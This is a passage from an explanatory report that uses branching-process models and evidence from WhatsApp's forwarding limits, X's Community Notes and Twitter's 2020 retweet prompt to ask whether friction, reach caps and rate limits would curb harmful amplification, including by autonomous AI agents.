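# Would friction and reach caps on autonomous AI agents curb harmful amplification?

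## How limits on sharing change the spread of a message

Messaging apps and social networks let a single post reach millions of people through repeated sharing. Their designers have mostly tried to make sharing quick, but since 2018 several companies have deliberately slowed the sharing of some content or limited how far it can spread, and researchers have studied some of the results. AI systems now also post, send messages and run software, often with nobody checking each action. Whether similar limits would hold back harmful content spread by AI agents depends partly on how such limits work, and fairly simple mathematics explains much of that.

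### The terms

Friction is any added step, delay or effort between wanting to share something and sharing it. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from outside sharing, the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. One common kind of friction is the sharing prompt, a message that asks users to reconsider, read or comment before sharing. *How can we combat online misinformation* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that asks people whether they would like to read an article before they share its headline.

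A reach cap limits how many people, chats or systems one message or one actor can reach. The best-known example is WhatsApp's rule that a user can forward a message to at most five chats at once. A cap can also be relative. Integrity Institute's *Flatten Virality Curves* proposes limiting the attention a user can receive to a multiple of that user's earlier reach. In practice, a cap can act as friction. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2018), in *Learning through the Grapevine*, point out that a user who hits a forwarding cap can still send the message to more people by hand, though this is tedious.

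A rate limit restricts how many actions an account or program may take in a given time. Twitter (now X), for example, capped automated tweeting. Per-account limits encourage account splitting, where a user spreads activity over many accounts to keep each one under the limit.

A virality circuit breaker pauses or slows the spread of a post that is spreading unusually fast. The name comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall steeply. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* proposes a version in which exponential growth would trigger the breaker, and normal sharing would resume if human reviewers found nothing wrong. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made circuit breakers its first recommendation to the platforms, Fortune (2020) reported. The policy expert Karen Kornbluh told the magazine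 that the aim was to pause algorithmic promotion while a company decides what to do, without having to take the post down.

Harmful amplification is the spread of false, abusive or dangerous content or instructions to many more recipients than the original actor reached. It can happen without anyone intending it. Jackson and colleagues retell the case of a tweet inviting people to watch a "street style shooting" at Oxford Circus in London, which meant the filming of a commercial. Within minutes, other users were passing on a warning about gunfire.

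An autonomous agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as posting or running software, without a person approving each one. One example is an assistant that researches a subject, writes a summary and posts it while its owner is asleep. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability.

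### Spread as a branching process

Take one original post, the seed. Some of the people who see it share it, some of the people who see those shares share it again, and the resulting chain of shares is a cascade. Mathematicians model this as a branching process: every share causes a random number of further shares, drawn each time from the same distribution. The average of that distribution is the reproduction number, R, a term from epidemiology. It has two factors:

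R = (chance that a recipient passes the message on) × (number of recipients per share)

If each share of a message reaches 30 people and 3% of them pass it on, R is 0.9. A forwarding limit lowers the number of recipients only for users who would otherwise have exceeded it. A sharing prompt lowers the chance that a recipient passes the message on. A pure delay lengthens the generation time, T (the average time between receiving a message and passing it on), without changing either factor.

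Real cascades fit this picture surprisingly well. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed 39,547 cascades of shared links from October 2010 and 7,736 cascades of tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage. In each set, R stayed roughly constant over many generations, at about 0.90 for the links and 0.46 for the referendum tweets. Both sets leave out posts that nobody shared, and the link data favoured popular links, so 0.90 describes fairly successful content.

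The value 1 divides two very different regimes. A seed causes R shares on average, those cause R² more, then R³, and so on. If R is below 1 the terms shrink and the sum is finite:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That is the expected size of a cascade, counting the seed. Total spread is this figure times the number of seeds. If R is above 1, the terms grow, and generation n contains about R^n shares. Growth continues until no new people are left to reach.

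### The same 20% cut, above and below the threshold

Suppose a platform introduces a measure that lowers R by 20%, roughly the fall in sharing that Twitter reported after it added a prompt in 2020. The effect on a message's spread depends almost entirely on how high R was before.

| R before | R after | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 | 0.37 | Expected cascade falls from 1.9 shares to 1.6 |
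| 0.90 | 0.72 | Expected cascade falls from 10 shares to 3.6 |
| 1.20 | 0.96 | Open-ended growth becomes an expected cascade of 25 shares |
| 3.00 | 2.40 | A generation of 1,000 shares arrives after 7.9 generations instead of 6.3 |

A 20% cut in R, the average number of new shares each share leads to, nearly stops content that was only just sustaining itself but hardly delays the content that spreads best. When R is 0.9, the cut removes nearly two-thirds of all sharing. When R is 3, it delays reaching 1,000 shares, which takes ln 1,000 / ln R generations, by about one and a half generations. The cut makes the largest difference when R is between 1 and 1.25, because it brings R below 1, where spread is no longer self-sustaining. Bringing R from 3 to below 1 would take a cut of more than two-thirds.

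It is harder to establish how much content has an R above 1. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) reports "branching factors" between 1.1 and 12.1 for four hashtags, three of them plainly about the Super Bowl. But its measure divides the number of copies of a message by the number of accounts those copies touched, which is not the same as Gleeson and colleagues' R. The results are at best a hint that some topics enter the fast regime for a while.

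Below the threshold, the number of seeds matters as much as R does. A thousand seeds at an R of 0.9 produce about 10,000 shares; after the 20% cut they produce about 3,600. Posting 2.8 times as many seeds cancels that reduction. This is a lot of extra work for people but may be none for a program, so a rate limit on posting does a different job from a measure that lowers R.

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted a more elaborate model to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. They simulated "nudges" that lowered sharing by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and total engagement fell by 15.2%, 26.4%, 40.3% and 55.6%, respectively. The small nudges reduced engagement by much more than they reduced sharing, as the theory predicts. All four results lie within two percentage points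 of those calculated from 1/(1 − R) with an R of 0.77. The match may be partly luck, because their model has a different structure, with attention that fades over time. But it suggests that even fairly viral election rumours responded, over their whole life, more like content below the threshold than above it.

### When delay alone helps

The formula for total shares, 1/(1 − R), does not include T, the time each step takes. If people are just as willing to share a message tomorrow as today, slowing each step changes when shares happen but not how many there are. In epidemiology, too, R describes spread per generation, as *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains, and converting it to a speed requires the interval between generations. The simplest version of the link, which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak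 characteristics* applies to mosquito-borne disease, is R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate. The doubling time is then T × ln 2 / ln R. With an R of 3, shares double every 38 minutes if each step takes an hour, and every 76 minutes if it takes two. The 20% cut in R from 3 to 2.4 slows growth about as much as making every step take 25% longer.

Slower growth helps in two situations. One is when people lose interest in content over time, as they quickly do on Twitter. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly checked the view counts of thousands of tweets in January 2023. Views per second peaked 72 seconds after posting on average, half of a typical tweet's first-day views arrived within 79.5 minutes, and about 95% of tweets drew a negligible number of further views after 24 hours.

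When interest in a message fades with time, a delay also lowers R, because people see the message when it is already stale. For illustration, suppose R starts at 3 and halves every 80 minutes as the post ages, and each step takes 20 minutes. The cascade grows for about two hours and then dies out, after roughly 350 shares in all. Doubling the time per step to 40 minutes reduces the total to about 44, even though people are just as willing to share a message of a given age. Cutting R by 20% instead, with the original timing, reduces it to about 87. This considerably softens the pessimistic result for strong content, since with fading interest even an R of 3 leads to a finite cascade, and modest limits shrink it substantially. However, the 80-minute figure comes from views of ordinary tweets, most of which hardly anyone saw, and the few posts that go viral may well age more slowly. Interest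 in rumours can also return. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' data, a quarter of the engagement with an incident came after its largest burst.

Slowing each step also helps when a correction or a moderator can reach people before the message does. If R is 3 and each step takes an hour, the latest generation has 729 shares when a correction arrives after six hours, compared with 27 if each step takes two hours.

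Measurements from X show how much those hours are worth. The site's Community Notes are corrections that volunteers write and rate, and that X displays under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received one with a weighted blend of similar posts that did not. Reposts after the note appeared were 46.1% lower than expected, but over a post's whole life the fall was only 11.6%, since much of the sharing had already happened. The split by speed is starker:

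| Note appeared after | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

For the first two days, a note remains fairly persuasive to whoever sees it, but its audience disappears. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the comparison between fast and slow notes is a correlation, and the posts that attract quick notes may differ in other ways. Many notes miss the useful window. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that published notes appear 65.7 hours after the post on average, and that only 11.5% of notes reach the agreement needed for publication.

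Simulations point the same way, though they disagree about how soon an intervention must happen. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model, removing every post about a rumour within 30 minutes cuts total posts by 93.8%, and doing so after four hours cuts them by 55.6%. A circuit breaker that lowers "virality" by 10% after four hours still cuts them by 45.3%. That last figure looks better than it should because virality is inside an exponential in their equations, so lowering it by 10% can reduce posts by far more than 10%. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) allows more time, finding that acting within two days of a surge in sentiment could reduce total exposure by a third.

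A delay on all sharing would also slow corrections that travel through the same network as the falsehood. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) examines corrections of this kind and finds that one released at once works about as well as blocking accounts, while one released a single step late works much less well. A delay therefore helps only when the correction has a quicker route, such as a label attached to the post itself, or when moderators are reviewing posts in the meantime. Friction can begin before anyone has identified a story as false, and *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) considers this the main advantage of such measures because agreement that a story is false takes so long.

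### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that each recipient independently shares the message with the same probability. But people have limited attention, and Gleeson and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that a user's chance of sharing any one message falls in proportion to the number of accounts the user follows. A limit that reduces the number of messages in everyone's feed might therefore make people more likely to share those that remain, which would partly offset the reduction in spread.

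A branching process also assumes that audiences do not overlap. Friends have friends in common, so later shares increasingly reach people who have already seen the message, and R gradually falls. This is one reason *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) recommends branching processes only for the first stages of a Twitter cascade.

The most serious omission is large hubs. Follower counts on Twitter run from zero to more than 100 million, and an average R is a poor guide to how a post from someone near the top of that range will spread. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* distinguishes broadcast, in which most retweets come straight from the original, from viral spread through long chains. Much of what looks viral is largely broadcast. For the posts that Slaughter and colleagues studied, the expected cascade without a note had 2,234 reposts, including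 1,571 in its widest single generation, usually the first. When one account supplies most of the audience, a 20% cut in willingness to share removes about 20% of the first generation and compounds only in later ones. A limit on forwarding does not stop followers from seeing the original directly.

R is also an average over chance outcomes, so a seed can fail even when R is well above 1. If the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent random events), about 6% of seeds die out at an R of 3 and about 12% at 2.4. This extra benefit from the cut is small and doesn't help against an actor who posts again.

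### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A limit on sharing can "work" in several ways. People may share less, which is the easiest effect to count, or a smaller proportion of what they share may be harmful. One can happen without the other. In Jahn and colleagues' simulation, friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not change their average quality. Quality rose only when the prompt also taught users to recognise good content, at best by more than a third. Even with that teaching, a great deal of friction made matters worse because it stopped people from using what they had learned.

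Jackson and colleagues reach a more favourable result for caps. They assume that a message may change each time someone retells it, so messages from far away are less reliable than those from nearby. Capping how many times a message can be passed on, or how many people each user can send it to, reduces the number of messages that arrive but raises the fraction that are accurate. The results differ because Jahn and colleagues model friction that applies regardless of a post's quality, and their posts do not degrade as they spread. A limit on retelling helps with rumours that become more exaggerated with each retelling, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a fabricated video that people forward intact.

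Because of the threshold, limits on sharing can change the mix of true and false news in another way. The two seem to spread by much the same mechanism. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes the network researchers Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander, who concluded that they differ "primarily in the basic infectiousness" of their spread, which amounts to a difference in R. If false posts have an R of 0.9, true ones have an R of 0.5, and seeds are equally common, false content makes up 83% of all shares, and a uniform 20% cut lowers this to 68%. If false posts instead have an R of 3 and true ones 0.9, the same cut mostly removes true posts.

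The third outcome, what people come to believe or do, is the least measured. Johansson and colleagues treat susceptibility, sharing and other behaviour separately when they compare interventions. This distinction matters because the notes on X cut later reposts by 46.1% but later views by only 13.5%, so many people still saw the posts but didn't share them. Slaughter and colleagues add that some of those users may have agreed with the post but preferred not to say so in public, and that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to accept it later, even if they doubted it at first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave belief out of their model and say the link between smaller cascades and less harm is unclear. Much of the evidence from real platforms comes from natural experiments, which use changes that researchers did not assign, such as a platform's new rule, to make comparisons. These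 usually provide good counts of shares but very little information about what anyone thought or did next.

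## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages

WhatsApp, owned by Meta (then Facebook), first limited forwarding in July 2018, after mobs in India killed people over rumours, many about child kidnappers, that had circulated on the app. There was no official tally, but the data journalism outlet IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks between January 2017 and July 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India*. WhatsApp had just begun to label forwarded messages. Poynter (2018) reported that the Indian government wanted more and threatened to sue.

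The company has since tightened the limits several times. WhatsApp has more than two billion users, so its limits are probably the largest test of a reach cap so far. They are also among the hardest to evaluate, because nobody outside a conversation, including the company, can read the messages.

### From 256 chats to one

Before July 2018, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once, and recipients could not tell it had been forwarded, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp first tested limits of 20 chats at once worldwide and five in India. It set the lower limit in India because people there forwarded more messages, photos and videos than anywhere else, according to its post *More changes to forwarding* (2018). The company also removed the quick-forward button next to media in India. In January 2019, after six months, it lowered the worldwide limit to five, according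 to Meyer's *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages* (2019).

On 7 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp made its forwarding limit much stricter for messages that had already been forwarded many times, allowing users to send them to only one chat at a time. It said that forwarding had increased significantly in the preceding weeks and that some users found the volume overwhelming. It also defended forwarding in general, saying that people use it to share helpful information, jokes and prayers.

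A third, less well-known rule followed in May 2022. Once a message has been forwarded, users can now forward it to only one group at a time. WhatsApp described this rule in 2024, in answers included in Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*. Mozilla had asked for a further "pause and reflect" step during elections. WhatsApp refused because more friction would restrict harmless messages even more, and because a limit for one country would miss voters living abroad.

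All of these rules limit the number of chats, not the number of people, and a chat can be a large group. The maximum size of a group was 256 in 2019 and rose to 1,500 in November 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members*. Forwarding a message to one full group therefore reaches more people today than forwarding it to five full groups did in 2019 (1,280 people). Most groups are far from full, so the reach of a typical forward has changed much less, but the cap is now considerably looser for someone with access to the biggest groups.

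### Counting forwards without reading messages

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the devices in a conversation decode its messages, so a forwarding rule cannot depend on what a message contains. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter. The counter goes up by one whenever a user forwards the message to another chat, and it does not record who wrote or previously sent the message. When the counter reaches five, a double arrow appears next to the message and users can forward it to only one chat at a time.

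Each copy of a message has its own counter, which measures the length of the chain of forwards behind that copy, not the total number of forwards. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) describes the "forwarded many times" label as the sign of a chain of at least five separate users. If one person forwards a video to a thousand chats in batches of five, every copy has a count of one and none gets the label.

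This means the 2020 rule takes effect late. Suppose one member of every chat forwards a message once, to as many chats as the rules allow. Under the limit of five, the message reaches 5 chats, then 25, 125, 625 and 3,125, or 3,905 in total, before the 2020 rule limits anyone to one chat. If all the chats are groups, the 2022 rule reduces that total to 25, because after the first step each person can forward the message to only one group. In theory, the 2022 rule is by far the strongest for groups, but WhatsApp's answers to Mozilla include figures only for the two earlier rules.

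### The company's figures

WhatsApp credits the limit of five with a fall of about 25% in forwarded messages worldwide. It reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages after it introduced the one-chat rule. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) covered the second figure on 27 April, less than three weeks after WhatsApp announced the rule. WhatsApp gave both percentages without the underlying counts or the periods it had compared.

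The choice of comparison period matters especially for the 70% figure, because WhatsApp introduced the rule in response to a surge in forwarding at the start of the pandemic. If the comparison was with those weeks, some of the fall might have happened anyway as the surge passed, and there is no way to tell how much.

Some of the fall also follows directly from the limit, since allowing one copy instead of five reduces the number of copies even if people forward just as often. If the number of forwarding decisions stayed the same, a 70% fall would mean that the average decision used to send a message to 3.3 chats and now sends it to one. But people could have repeated the forward for each chat, and on the company's numbers most did not. A small amount of tedium was therefore enough to stop a lot of forwarding, which is useful evidence about how friction affects people.

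The figures don't show whether the missing messages were false. WhatsApp cannot check, and outside samples suggest that highly forwarded messages are mostly not misinformation. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues collected 1,391 messages with the "forwarded many times" label from 180 volunteers. Their annotators classed over 25% of the Indian messages as misinformation, 30% of the Indonesian ones and 10% of the Colombian ones. The samples were small and unusual (the Indian volunteers were 31 Hindu men from one village), so the percentages are only a rough guide. If the one-chat rule reduced all highly forwarded messages equally, then at the Indian rate it removed up to three other messages for every false one. WhatsApp accepts that its rules hold back many benign messages.

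The figures also can't show whether people stopped passing a message on or copied it instead. When someone pastes a text into a new message, or saves a video and uploads it again, the new message has a forward count of zero, so in the company's statistics it looks the same as a forward that the limit prevented. The Mozilla Foundation complained more broadly that WhatsApp has never explained how it judges whether the limits disrupt disinformation campaigns, or whether it looks at anything besides the number of forwards.

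### A simulation of the limit

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, published in September 2019, is an independent assessment by Melo, Vieira and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil and MIT. The researchers used open invitation links to join 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, with about 389,000 users altogether. They collected messages from 60 days before each country's election until 15 days after it. They tracked images, which people usually pass on unaltered, with a fingerprinting method that recognises near-identical pictures.

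The groups were closely connected. When the researchers linked groups that shared a member, 93% of the groups in India formed a single network, in which two groups were on average about three steps apart. Some Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups. The largest network contained a smaller share of the groups in Brazil (65%) and Indonesia (55%).

Melo and colleagues then simulated the spread of a message through these networks with a susceptible-exposed-infected model, which they borrowed from epidemiology. A susceptible user has not seen the message. An exposed user has received it in a group but has not shared it, and an infected user shares it. The simulation begins with one infected user, picked at random, and proceeds in rounds. Three parameters control it:

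- α, the "virality", is the probability that an infected user shares the message.
- β is the probability that an exposed user becomes infected.
- φ, the forward limit, is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message. Everyone in those groups is then exposed.

The team compared the forwarding limit at the time (φ = 5) with the earlier limit (φ = 20) and the original limit (φ = 256). The limit of 256 still applied to broadcast lists, a separate feature for sending one message to many contacts.

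With α and β both at 0.1, about 60 rounds were enough to reach the entire network under any of the three limits, and lower limits slowed the spread only slightly. The effect looked much larger when the researchers varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured the time until every user was infected. The paper is inconsistent about the size of this delay. Its results section gives a factor of ten at any level of virality, while its conclusion gives up to a factor of 100 compared with the limit of 256. The time to infect every user depends heavily on those who are hardest to reach. A few people in poorly connected groups can greatly delay full spread even if most users see the message almost as early as before, which may be why the limits seemed to matter so little in the first comparison.

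The paper concludes that the limits delay messages but cannot stop highly viral ones from reaching the whole network. I think the second claim is weaker than it looks, because messages cannot die out in the basic model. Infected users never lose interest, and the simulation runs until everybody is infected, so a limit can only cause a delay. In the branching model, a message dies out if its reproduction number is below 1, and a cap can lower the number that far.

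Melo and colleagues did run a version in which the message expires after a fixed number of rounds. A message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 reached nearly all. But they ran this version only with the limit of five, so they left out the most useful comparison, how many more people the same short-lived message would have reached under a limit of 20 or 256.

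The researchers' data suggest that this could matter a great deal, because about 80% of the images that appeared more than once had disappeared from the groups within two days. If a limit makes a message spread ten times more slowly, most images might stop circulating long before they cross the network. But the benefit depends on who is forwarding. When the researchers added realistic waiting times and kept the limit of five, a message in Indonesia took more than two weeks to infect 80% of users. In India, with the gaps between posts observed there, it reached 60% of users in 200 minutes. More than half of the repeat posts in the Indian data came within ten minutes of the previous one. When the researchers looked into why, they found more automated, spam-like posting than in the other two countries.

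A delay can also give corrections time to arrive, but few seem to reach WhatsApp groups. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which a member challenged a false claim, and false stories often came back after fact-checkers had debunked them. In some countries, WhatsApp offers a button that searches the web for the text of a highly forwarded message. Melo and colleagues proposed a stronger measure, a temporary "quarantine" that would switch off forwarding for suspect users and content, especially during elections.

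Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the simulation. MIT Technology Review's *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation* presented it as a sign that the change was working, while Poynter (2019) presented it as a sign that the limit had been less effective than people assumed. Poynter added a case from Brazil, where the education minister had claimed that university campuses were full of naked people. The limit of five was already in force, yet circulation of old and out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950% within 24 hours. The case shows that a limit of five does not prevent a sudden surge, but it does not show how large the surge would have been without the limit.

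### Getting around the limits

People found ways around WhatsApp's measures almost immediately. Poynter reported that by July 2018, fact-checkers in Brazil had seen users remove the "forwarded" label by saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages. This also resets the count of forwards, so it gets around the one-chat rule that came two years later. A simpler method is to forward a message to five chats, then forward it again to five more.

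The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups for political discussion in Brazil. It found that users could easily bypass the forwarding limits to share media. It also compared the labels on duplicates of the same media. The abstract reports that 59% of duplicated content that WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times" did not receive the flag. This wording is confusing, but it probably means that the same image or video also appeared in the groups without its label. It is unclear whether the percentage counts distinct files or individual copies.

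On either reading, the 59% figure shows that the label, and the rule attached to it, miss much of the content that is circulating widely. It does not measure deliberate evasion, because the counter follows each copy separately. A copy near the start of a chain has no label even if another copy of the same video has passed through ten people. Two users may also have uploaded the same video independently.

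Saving and re-uploading a video is a nuisance for most people, and WhatsApp's figures suggest that even small nuisances deter many of them. They are less of an obstacle to a political campaign with paid staff, and no obstacle to a program that posts automatically. WhatsApp deals with automation separately by banning accounts, and told Mozilla that it bans over eight million a month for bulk or automated messaging. The obvious way around these bans is to split the messaging across several accounts. Poynter quoted a Brazilian fact-checker who suspected that activists in the 2018 election had used foreign SIM cards to avoid WhatsApp's restrictions on spam.

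### Harmful messages while the limits were in force

Public political groups are not typical of WhatsApp, where most conversations are private. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) covers mainly private groups, using chats donated by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The survey team recruited donors from 100 villages, with quotas for age, caste and religion. The data cover October 2023 to June 2024 and contain 5,158,879 messages from 5,953 groups, with a median of 104 members per group.

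A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items with the "forwarded many times" label and identified 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. The researchers could see when an item appeared in each group but not where it had come from. They inferred likely links from timing, assuming that a short gap between an item's appearances in two groups made a direct link more probable. They then estimated the full cascade, assuming that their sample contained about 2% of all groups.

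The result for each item is a tree with breadth b, the number of further groups each group passes the message to, and depth h, the number of steps in the tree. Such a tree contains (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1) groups. The last column of the table applies this formula to the averages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Type of message | Breadth | Depth | Implied number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
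| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | 990 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | 910 |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Other items "forwarded many times" | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
| Items the fact-checker did not examine | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

Small differences in breadth and depth add up to large differences in reach. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as normal messages that also have the "forwarded many times" label. The second comparison is fairer because the fact-checker looked for harm only among items that had already spread widely, so the first partly compares popular items with unpopular ones.

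The absolute sizes are much less certain than the ranking. The estimated breadth for misinformation rises to 4.24 if the sample contained 1% of groups instead of 2%, and falls to 3.13 if it contained 5%, but harmful messages rank above the others in each case. In tests on simulated cascades, the method overestimated the depth of short-lived ones by 17% to 25%. A message's format explains little of the gap between harmful messages and others. Videos made up about 87% of the hate speech and propaganda, but being a video added only 0.04 to a message's breadth, compared with 0.33 for being misinformation.

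These results don't prove that the limits failed, because WhatsApp had introduced all three rules before the first of these messages was sent, so the study has no period or place without them for comparison. Under the old limit of 256, harmful messages might have reached ten times as many people as normal ones, or the gap might have been the same. The study does show that the limits have not removed the advantage of harmful content. There was little reason to expect that they would, since they apply to every message regardless of what it says.

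More encouragingly, the same data show fewer messages at each successive forwarding count from one to four. Liu and colleagues list 803,607 messages with a count of one, 179,204 with two, 70,262 with three, 34,192 with four and 74,037 with five or more. Up to four, each count has between 22% and 49% as many messages as the one before. If the decline from five onwards is steady, the ratio there is about 68% per step. These ratios are a crude stand-in for the reproduction number, because they leave out one-to-one chats and treat re-uploaded copies as new messages. They also rise along the chain, presumably because the messages forwarded many times are the ones people most want to pass on. Still, all of the ratios are below 1, and in this range a modest further cut in forwarding removes a disproportionate share of the total.

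WhatsApp could have measured the effect of its first limit fairly well. From July 2018 to January 2019, users in India could forward to five chats and users elsewhere to 20, which created a very large natural experiment. The company reported only that the limit had "significantly reduced" forwarding around the world. Outside researchers had no comparable data at the time. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the donation tool that supplied the Uttar Pradesh messages, but the tool came too late to record private groups before the 2019 and 2020 rules. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published randomised trial or independent before-and-after study of the limits. The increase in group size to 1,500 offers another chance, because researchers who already collect donated chats could check whether highly forwarded messages reach more people in the months after the change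 than in the months before it.

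## Prompts before sharing: Twitter in 2020 and the experiments on clicks and reminders

WhatsApp limits how far a single forward can reach, whereas a sharing prompt is meant to make people less likely to pass a message on at all. Twitter tried one around the 2020 US presidential election. Most tweets are public, unlike WhatsApp messages, so outside researchers could check the company's account of what happened. Randomised experiments by economists and psychologists on similar prompts help explain why Twitter's version reduced sharing but did not improve what people shared.

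### Twitter's comment box

A Twitter user can share a tweet unchanged (a retweet) or with a comment (a quote tweet). From 20 October 2020, two weeks before the election, pressing the retweet button opened a box for a comment. Users who left the box empty could still post an ordinary retweet, so the change added little more than one extra tap.

About a week after the election, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets had fallen by 23% since the change, quote tweets had risen by 26%, and the two combined had fallen by 20%. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up about 6% of the total. For every 100 shares before the change, about 22 retweets disappeared and fewer than two quote tweets replaced them. In most cases, a user who decided against a retweet didn't share the tweet at all.

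Twitter said the change had slowed misleading information, but only because people were sharing less of everything. It gave no separate figure for misleading tweets. On 16 December it brought back the ordinary retweet button, saying that the prompt did not appear to have added context. Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters.

The 20% figure compares sharing before and after the change, but other things changed in those weeks too. Twitter stopped recommending tweets from accounts that a user did not follow, and it showed personalised trending topics only when its staff had added context. People saw its messages about postal voting and delayed results 389 million times. The election also produced a record amount of conversation. Fewer recommendations probably reduced retweeting and the election probably increased it, so the prompt's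 effect could be larger or smaller than 20%.

### Which news outlets lost retweets

*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) studies Twitter's 2020 change using more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets. Retweets of these outlets fell by over 15% on average, roughly in line with Twitter's own figures.

Twitter had hoped to slow misinformation in particular, so the two economists compared outlets that third parties rate as unreliable with outlets of better quality. The unreliable ones did not lose more retweets, and may have lost fewer. The political gap was much larger, with retweets falling by around 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones. If both groups had started with the same number of retweets, conservative outlets would have ended up with about 54% of the total.

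Ershov and Morales conclude that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. They rejected several other explanations, including differences in the number of bots, in the outlets' criticism of technology companies and in how likely their tweets were to go viral. In separate data on individual users, conservatives changed their behaviour less than liberals did. Tweets by college football teams from mainly Republican counties were also less affected than tweets by teams from Democratic ones. This suggests that the two groups reacted differently to the prompt whatever they were sharing, but it does not explain why.

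This small change to a button also reduced visits from Twitter to news outlets' own websites. The drop was larger for liberal outlets.

Ershov and Morales call the policy a failure because it did not reduce misinformation relative to factual news and it held back one side's news more than the other's. That seems right about the mix of news. But their data cover only tweets by news outlets, so they cannot show how the prompt affected false election claims by politicians and ordinary users. Rating whole outlets is also imprecise, because an unreliable outlet publishes plenty of true stories.

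### Whether users thought harder

Twitter's theory behind the comment box was that people who have to put a thought into words may notice that it is weak, and then write something better or decide not to share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, using 82,617 US users from a random sample. They used software to label each quote tweet for qualities such as whether it gave evidence and was respectful, and compared each user's comments before and during the change.

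The comments got slightly worse. The share offering evidence or reasons fell from 22.8% to 21.5%, the share showing empathy or respect fell from 39.2% to 36.7%, and the average length fell from 71 characters to 67. The prompt turned some silent retweets into very short comments, which would lower the average even if people put as much work as before into the comments they already meant to write.

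Only one measure changed as Twitter wanted, and it showed users taking slightly longer to quote a tweet. But Zhang and colleagues measured that time from when the original tweet appeared, and it averaged about eight days both before and during the change. An average that long mostly reflects people quoting old tweets, so it is a poor measure of how long users paused at the comment box.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the change made frequent quoters more deliberative, but their coefficients support a weaker claim. The decline was smaller for users who had often quoted tweets before, but reasoning improved only for users whose quotes made up more than about two-thirds of all their tweets. For length and respect, the threshold was over 80%. Quotes made up 6.6% of tweets across the whole sample.

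The study also counts the period up to 28 December as part of the change, although Twitter announced the end of the prompt on 16 December. If the ordinary button returned that day, it was in use for almost a fifth of that period, and the study's estimates are probably a little too small. This is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement.

### The price of one more click

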